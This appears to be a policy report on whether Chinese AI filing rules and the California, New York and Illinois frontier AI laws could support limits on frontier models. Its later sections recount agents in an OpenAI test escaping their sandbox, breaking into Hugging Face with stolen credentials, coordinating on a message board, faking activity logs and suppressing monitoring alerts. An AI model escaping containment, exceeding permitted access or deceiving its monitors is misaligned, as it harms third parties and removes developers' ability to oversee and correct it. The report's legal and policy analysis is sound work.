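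Legal scholars have proposed draft AI laws. One from Nanjing University, published in April, is only 13 pages long and would leave the details to later regulations. It would prohibit certain uses, such as terrorism and the manipulation of minors, and create a class of high-risk activities. One test for that class is a capability for "social mobilization", a phrase also used in the 2018 rules.

It is harder to judge how much officials care about frontier risk. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By September 2026 the newsletter's index listed a brief about the AI regulator flagging loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes policymakers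 preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about. But when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown the same month, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Beijing seems to take the danger more seriously than it did a year ago but still does not want to slow down.

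### Emergency powers

Chinese officials who wanted to stop a dangerous model immediately might use the Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, instead of the AI rules. It allows the government in charge of an emergency to forbid or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close premises, and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. Officials could apply these powers to a data center without stretching the law much.

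Officials seem to think of AI in these terms. The national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security. TC260's guidelines describe how providers should handle their side of an incident. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control, and version 3.0 of the framework has nearly the same wording.

The law has problems as the basis for a lasting limit, though. It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health events and public security incidents. An attack by runaway agents might count as an accident or a security incident, and officials would have different powers in each case. A training run that has harmed nobody probably counts as neither, unless officials could show that harm was imminent. Officials also have to end the emergency measures once they have the danger under control. So they could use the law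 to switch off one system, or perhaps many for a while, but it would be an awkward way to keep every developer below a fixed limit for years.

### Would new standards be enough?

Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, makes the most specific case that the filing system could be applied to frontier models. Hogue-Spears is an independent researcher, and the column appeared in August in Compliance Week, a trade magazine. Its title refers to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that Washington restricted in June because of its hacking abilities. Hogue-Spears thinks a Chinese company will build a comparable model before long, and that Beijing will then need to add very little to its existing system.

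Hogue-Spears claims that moving the assessment from content to capabilities "requires no new legal theory, only new standards", which would set out what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. Three additions would fit into the existing procedure: disclosure of advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, stricter control of changes after a model is retrained or connected to new tools, and conditions on access. Hogue-Spears suggests building on version 2.0 of the TC260 framework, which already grades systems by intelligence and scale of use and recommends circuit breakers under human authority.

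Hogue-Spears predicts that Beijing would let companies keep building, test the model with agencies and trusted institutions, offer it through monitored interfaces, and later give consumers a reduced version. This would be a limit on release rather than a halt to development.

For a chatbot that a company wants to offer to the Chinese public, I think, the argument mostly works.

Article 17 does not specify what the security assessment must cover, so officials can take the content from technical standards. TC260 can write those quickly. It published a draft of the first set of safety requirements in October 2023 and the final version in February 2024. No law required companies to follow the document, but they did because provincial offices tested against it. It became a national standard only in November 2025, and it is still formally a recommendation. If TC260 added tests of hacking ability,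 a company that failed them might not receive a filing number.

The 2024 document warned companies about AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, or help someone make malware or biological weapons. But none of these dangers are among the 31 risks that reviewers count.

### Where the design gets in the way

A frontier limit built on the filing system would cover only public services. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts a laboratory that keeps its model in-house, and a standard written to support the Measures cannot widen their scope, however demanding its tests. Hogue-Spears acknowledges the exemption but does not treat it as a problem, because the column is about release.

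A frontier limit would have to treat it as one. TC260's new framework gives the example of a model that broke out of its test environment and into outside systems, which can happen before a company has launched anything.

The CAC could amend Article 2, but Chinese administrative law would limit what the amendment could do. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, only national statutes, State Council regulations or decisions, and some local legislation can create a licence, so a ministry's own rules cannot. This has hardly restrained the CAC so far, because it calls its licence a filing. But that gives it control only over companies that need a filing number, and no company needs one to start a training run. To forbid a run, the CAC would need an order with legal force, and a standing permit system would probably require action by the State Council or the legislature. Hogue-Spears is therefore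 wrong that limits on training would need "only new standards".

The reviewers' test criteria are easier to change, but nobody has changed them yet. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a new safety benchmark because, it said, existing frameworks were inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists the benchmark's six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, the same number as the CAC's filing standard, so the centre has probably reused that list. None of the six dimensions covers dangerous capabilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons.

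Chinese institutions can run tests of that kind. The think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform for frontier risks and reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold. The filing system doesn't require such results, and it may lack people who could judge them.

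Companies also publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had the result out by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and some disclosure but no matching result for the other 13.

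SemiAnalysis adds that companies may have tested privately. That caveat is important in China, where a service can pass two rounds of official tests without the public seeing any scores. The count also goes back to 2021, before the filing existed. The count is good evidence that outsiders can't check the safety of Chinese models, but weaker evidence that nobody has tested them. Most developers don't routinely publish reports on their models' capabilities, so under Hogue-Spears's proposal officials would have no existing practice to make compulsory and would have to start with whatever the companies keep in their files.

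A review before release matters most for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because it is the last chance to stop the model. Hogue-Spears calls open-weight models the hardest decision for Beijing, because developers cannot recall the weights and because open models are China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad. TC260 notes in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot push a fix to every copy.

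The filing rules fit open-weight releases poorly. Posting weights for download is not obviously a service to the Chinese public, and the rules do not cover a foreign user who runs the model in their own country. Officials could still put informal pressure on a developer. Concordia AI noted in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was being released in stages, so developers can hold something back when they choose to. But the incentives favour openness. The July briefing at which Jiang promised a faster AI law also included the news that Chinese models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide.

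### Every extension reached something new

A defender of Hogue-Spears could reasonably reply that the CAC has repeatedly written new rules to extend its security assessments. In 2021 one could have objected that the assessments were for websites and could not apply to algorithms. By 2022 they covered news feeds, and later rules added synthetic video and then chatbots. The deep-synthesis rules also cover the companies that supply the technology, as well as consumer apps, and the generative AI rules cover training data, which a company collects long before it has a service. On this view, the CAC could extend the assessments to training runs in the same way.

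The CAC has been willing to extend its reach and good at doing so, using the same staff and registry. But it did this by issuing new rules, which took four to twelve months each, not by quietly updating a standard. It has also never dropped the condition that somebody offers a service to the public. Even the duties on training data apply because the model will end up in such a service. A rule on training runs would be the first to cover a company with no public product, and the CAC would need a way to find out about the run other than an application to launch.

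How hard that step would be depends a lot on the AI law. If the legislature gives a regulator the power to license the development of certain models, the CAC could probably write the detailed rules within a year, judging by its past pace. If the law resembles the Nanjing draft, which lists a few forbidden uses and leaves the rest for later, regulators would still lack the power to stop a training run.

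## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require, and what powers do they give?

Unlike the Chinese filing rules, California's SB 53 covers companies that train a powerful model but never offer it to the public. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Some of a frontier developer's duties concern models that it uses only in-house. It doesn't need permission to train or release a model.

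California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of it and use nearly identical definitions. Both take effect on January 1, 2027.

### Who has to comply

Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the 10^26-operation threshold, so a model can cross it after its initial training. For example, if a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the finished model is a frontier model.

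An ordinary frontier developer has fairly light duties. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but almost no revenue would therefore have only the lighter duties, even if it trained the most capable model in the world.

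California's law requires release reports and incident reports only for models above the threshold. For other models, it only encourages developers to report incidents. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says most of the company's 2026 models fall below the threshold. If Anthropic counts the way the statute does, California can't require either report for them.

### What a large developer has to do

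A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company thinks a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards for such models, the review before the company releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or define adequate safeguards. The company must review the framework once a year and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

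"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight,
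- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and similar basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in the system card, the technical document that many of them already publish with a model. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release.

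Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco starts a training run in January, gives the finished model to its own researchers in April and releases it in July. The developer doesn't have to tell the state anything in January. Cal OES might learn about the model in June, if the quarterly summary mentions it, and the public gets the transparency report in July. In China, officials would have tested the model before its release. If the developer had kept the model in-house, the Chinese filing system would not have applied, but Cal OES would still have received the quarterly summaries.

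### Which incidents count

SB 53 obliges every frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results.
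4. The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after people have been hurt or the damage is enormous. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report it. Only the fourth could serve as an early warning, and the developer makes the first judgment about whether the risk has materially increased. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers and did $10 million in damage would probably be reportable only if it had also deceived its own developer. A similar break-in happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

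California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened.

The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES must review the report, but SB 53 doesn't authorise the office to demand logs, question staff or visit the company. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more.

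### Who may read the reports

The public can't obtain incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports, because SB 53 exempts all three from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymised, aggregated overview of incidents each year.

Under SB 53, Cal OES and the Attorney General may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law does not list internal-use summaries among the material they may share, and it requires Cal OES to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. An official who read something alarming in a summary would therefore have no clear authority under SB 53 to send it to the federal government.

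New York has looser rules on sharing reports. Under the amended RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the responsible office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have for exchanging confidential information. This would be existing capacity not yet used for AI, since New York put its AI office inside its financial regulator.

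Cal OES may also accept a federal incident reporting rule as a substitute for its own, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. A company that chose the federal rule could then stop sending incident reports to Cal OES. New York allows the same substitution but requires a copy of every report.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

Cal OES can't inspect anything under SB 53, so it relies heavily on company employees to find out whether a report is true. The law protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and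 send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois has similar protections and also lets employees report to its state agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

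Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing a fine under it. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap, but their maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

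### What New York and Illinois changed

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York had already passed its own bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that aligned it with California's and signed them on March 27, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Illinois enacted its law on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

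| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Cal OES receives reports; the Department of Technology reviews the definitions | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General |
| Rulemaking power | Only to accept federal reporting rules as equivalent | Rules to implement the act, which may add reporting and publication duties | No general power; the agency posts guidance on its website |
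| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly audit by an independent third party |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

New York's agency looks the most like a regulator. The Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation and enforcement for almost a decade, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The AI office, DIGIT, announced its first full-time hire in September, when Hochul appointed Marc Gilman deputy director for the RAISE Act. Department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, 2026). In November DIGIT opened its registration portal, and a week later the Attorney General announced a new unit to enforce AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates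 AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state is also starting an institute at Binghamton University to test powerful AI systems (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026), but the RAISE Act does not require companies to give the institute their models.

DIGIT's power to write rules is the most useful new power for anyone planning a frontier limit. DIGIT may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and the statute's examples include information after an incident. This arguably allows a rule requiring developers to announce each large training run in advance. If so, New York could use regulation to get the information a compute limit would need most, which neither SB 53 nor the Chinese filing rules provide. DIGIT has no power to forbid a run, because that would be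 neither a reporting nor a publication requirement.

New York and Illinois also have a requirement that resembles a licence. Once the acts take effect, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the agency's costs before it develops, releases or runs a frontier model in either state. Because the requirement applies to development, it covers models that a company never releases. But the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither law lists any grounds for refusing one. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which over a year is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that makes just over $500 million.

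The Chinese filing also began as a record, and the CAC turned it into a permit by withholding filing numbers until it was satisfied. New York's wording leaves a little room for something similar, because the statement has to contain "all the information required by the office". Officials might be able to call a statement incomplete. Rejecting a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous would be much harder, because the company could sue and ask which section of the law allows it.

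Illinois's main addition is that, from 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The company may insist on security measures, such as letting the auditor read documents only on its premises. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The state receives a redacted copy of the report.

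The audit is the closest any of the three laws comes to checking the information companies provide. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which mostly means checking that the company has a framework and follows it, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also predicts a shortage of auditors, because accounting firms may lack AI expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

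### What no agency can do

These laws give no agency in the three states the power to forbid a training run, block a release or order a company to shut down a model. When a large developer breaks the rules, the state's Attorney General can ask a court to impose a financial penalty. California's SB 53 also allows injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), but only for whistleblowers who have suffered retaliation.

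A company's own framework could come closer to a limit. Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that can carry out a major cyberattack alone until certain safeguards are in place, then releases one without them. That would violate SB 53, which requires the company to comply with its framework. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company in the large class, and the model would stay on the market. The total penalty might depend heavily on how a court counted violations, which the statute doesn't explain. If each day of release were a separate violation, the penalty would grow quickly.

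The developer could also avoid the violation by weakening the promise before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. This would bring bad publicity, and perhaps attention from the legislature. The law lets a company abandon its commitments but makes it harder to do so quietly.

Governor Hochul said in September that New York could also require safeguards like an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

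### Trust but verify

The legislature deliberately left out stronger powers. It based SB 53 on recommendations from the expert group whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined an approach called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, gives the fullest account of the approach since then.

Its authors describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. The authors describe the law as a first step that will inform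 later policies, and write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

SB 53 requires companies to disclose many things but provides few ways for anyone to verify them. Ziosi and colleagues seem to agree, at least in part, since they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement. Some of this is now happening in Illinois, through its audit, and in New York, through its testing institute.

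An evidence-first policy also needs evidence to arrive while there is still time to use it, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are reported only after harm has occurred. The quarterly summaries are more useful for this because they cover models that are still inside the company, and officials could learn a lot from a trend across several companies. But the companies decide what goes into each summary, so Cal OES needs staff who can read them critically. It seems to be hiring some, and Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie report's authors, has since moved there. Another author has moved to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small pool of staff.

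Not everyone who supports disclosure wants to use it as a step towards limits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A frontier limit is a prescriptive rule, so the same argument could count against ever adopting one. Ziosi and colleagues leave the question of whether to adopt limits to later policymakers with better evidence.

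### What a later law could reuse

The definition of who is covered is the easiest part to reuse, and Illinois has already reused it. The Illinois bill had been idle since April 2025 when the Senate revived it on May 7, 2026. The Senate amended it four times, and both houses had passed it by May 29, with a House vote of 110 to 0, according to the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Three weeks is very fast for a law on a technical subject. The bill probably moved quickly partly because it borrowed text and partly because it prohibits nothing, and a limit on frontier AI would not pass the House unanimously.

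The threshold number is the weak part of the definition. The definition would still suit a compute limit in one important way, because it covers companies that intend to cross the threshold as well as companies that already have. A legislature could therefore apply a prohibition when a company intends to cross, without rewriting the definition.

The laws give agencies little power to correct that number. California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations, but it must consider good criteria for a compute limit, including whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify this. The New York and Illinois agencies can also recommend changes to their acts in yearly reports. New York's agency can write rules to implement its act, but probably can't use them to replace a figure the legislature set.

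The reporting channels could be reused for limits on frontier AI with little change. California already has one channel for incidents and a confidential one for risks from developers' internal use of their models. Developers could use the confidential channel to meet a new duty to report training runs or computing power, but California would first have to loosen its sharing rules so that officials could pass the information on. The agencies would need to change more. Two of the three are emergency-management offices, which are used to coordinating disaster response but not to licensing an industry. New York's financial regulator has much more experience supervising reluctant companies.

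A company's duty to follow its own framework may be the most valuable part, although it looks weak now. The law already requires a company to define dangerous capabilities, test for them, and decide on that basis whether to release a model or use it widely in-house. A legislature that wanted a capability limit could keep that procedure but set the threshold itself and decide what happens when a model crosses it. The amendment might be only a page long, but enforcing it would require an agency able to tell whether the company had tested honestly, and a penalty large enough that the company would rather hold the model back than pay.

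## What happened when the state reporting rules met their first serious incident?

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's servers. OpenAI probably had no duty to report this, even though it is the kind of event that people who argue for incident reporting usually have in mind.

### The break-in

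In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. To measure their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains. OpenAI told the agents to hack, but only inside the test, and kept them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with one narrow connection to the outside. The agents found an unknown flaw in that connection, reached the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. They then used stolen credentials to help them get into its systems.

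The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other notes, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or data.

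Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, running on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, but says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an independent report. OpenAI had voluntarily given them access but limited their review to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. So the public knows a good deal about what the agents did but much less about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

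### Did the law require a report?

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, that California law arguably did not require the company to report the incident. The same would be true in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect, because all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories in that definition require actual harm.

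One of these concerns a model's weights and requires an injury. Public accounts of the attack on Hugging Face describe stolen credentials and datasets, not stolen weights, and nobody has reported an injury.

Another covers a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The type of event fits surprisingly well, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the break-in fell far short of the casualties or damage that the definition requires.

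The loss-of-control category, which seems the obvious fit, also requires death or bodily injury, so a developer could lose control of its agents every week and have nothing to report under it. OpenAI has since told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. An incident must meet three conditions to count. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have met the first, deceiving the developer to get round its controls, because they had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But the agents may have just used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity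 logs, which looks much more like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring.

KQED treats the second condition, which exempts certain tests, as decisive because the agents escaped during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company.

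They considered the third condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties described in the statute. But the condition concerns risk, and hundreds of agents joined an attack that no person ordered, which is some evidence that a much worse attack is possible. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase, so a company could reasonably decide either way and would have a respectable legal argument for not reporting.

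Arnold and Llerena's deeper objection is that the test is circular. Someone usually has to investigate an incident to know whether it involved deception or revealed a new level of risk, but the purpose of a report is to give officials the information they need to start investigating.

A report would also have given the state little information, and perhaps late. SB 53 requires little more than a short statement of what happened. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been similar incidents before and how quickly OpenAI alerted those affected. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 16, its 15-day deadline would have been July 31, ten days after it told the public. Under the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois, it would have had to report by July 19, two days before it told the public.

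### "Did not meet the threshold"

California's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack on August 10. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs, but Cal OES does not seem to have changed its view since. It later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but the attack on Hugging Face was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

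Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

Outsiders can't easily settle that question. The public can read the companies' frameworks, but incident reports are confidential, so it can't tell whether a developer has had no reportable incidents or has failed to report one. The quarterly summaries on internal use are also confidential, so nobody outside OpenAI and Cal OES can check whether the company's spring summary mentioned the irregular activity it noticed in May. The first official hint may come in 2027, when Cal OES begins publishing its yearly anonymised overview.

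Other incidents also fell outside the law. Mission Local lists cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems, and one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. In October, OpenAI published a finding that may come closer to the deception category. According to the state's later lawsuit, the company discovered that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively and outside a test, the company would have to report it as long as the only remaining condition, about catastrophic risk, was also met.

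### An earlier complaint about OpenAI's framework

SB 53 had already faced a different test in February, over large developers' duty to follow their own safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out both sides.

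OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in its framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards meant to keep a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

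OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, so it considered the safeguards unnecessary.

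The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, while an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

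The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no public enforcement action over the model seems to have followed. It therefore remains unclear whether a company can resolve an ambiguity in its framework in its own favour in a document released alongside a model. If it can, it could avoid having to publish and justify a weaker version of the framework. A court might not accept this, but none has had to decide, so for now the duty to follow a framework is only as strict as the company's wording.

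### California sues under older laws

In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16, the state sued.

The lawsuit does not rest on SB 53. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's public nuisance provisions, which protect rights that a community shares. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a claim-by-claim summary on the forum LessWrong, also lists no claim under SB 53.

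This seems odd at first, because the allegations sound like breaches of SB 53's rules on frameworks and misleading statements. The state says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. SB 53 also has much higher penalties, up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 per violation for each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total under the Unfair Competition Law would be only $400,000.

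This is probably because Bonta wants a court order more than a fine. SB 53 provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases, whereas under the older laws a judge can order OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices, fix whatever is causing the nuisance and surrender any profits from the violations. SB 53 also has no rule like the principle Bonta described to reporters, "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

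The investigation also produced information that the reporting system had not. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's office more than 80 losses of control, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state still accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it has cooperated constructively and that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

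Other states have also turned to general law. After the break-in, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In its letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), the coalition cited possible violations of consumer protection and data-privacy statutes. Vinyas notes that some of the other states are seeking much more in their lawsuits than California is, including a halt to evaluating or developing new models until third parties verify adequate guardrails. If a judge granted that, one company would face a frontier limit that no legislature had passed.

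One reader of Vinyas's summary doubted that California's lawsuit would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while the case is pending.

### Did SB 53 make any difference?

The case against SB 53 is strong. Hugging Face found the attack, OpenAI chose to explain it, outside researchers investigated with OpenAI's permission, and the Attorney General sued under older laws. All of this could have happened without SB 53. The state did have untapped capacity to respond, but it came from the Attorney General's ordinary powers rather than from SB 53.

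Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. An auditor might well have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring was weak. The kill switch would probably have helped less, because OpenAI says it didn't know that anything needed to be shut down.

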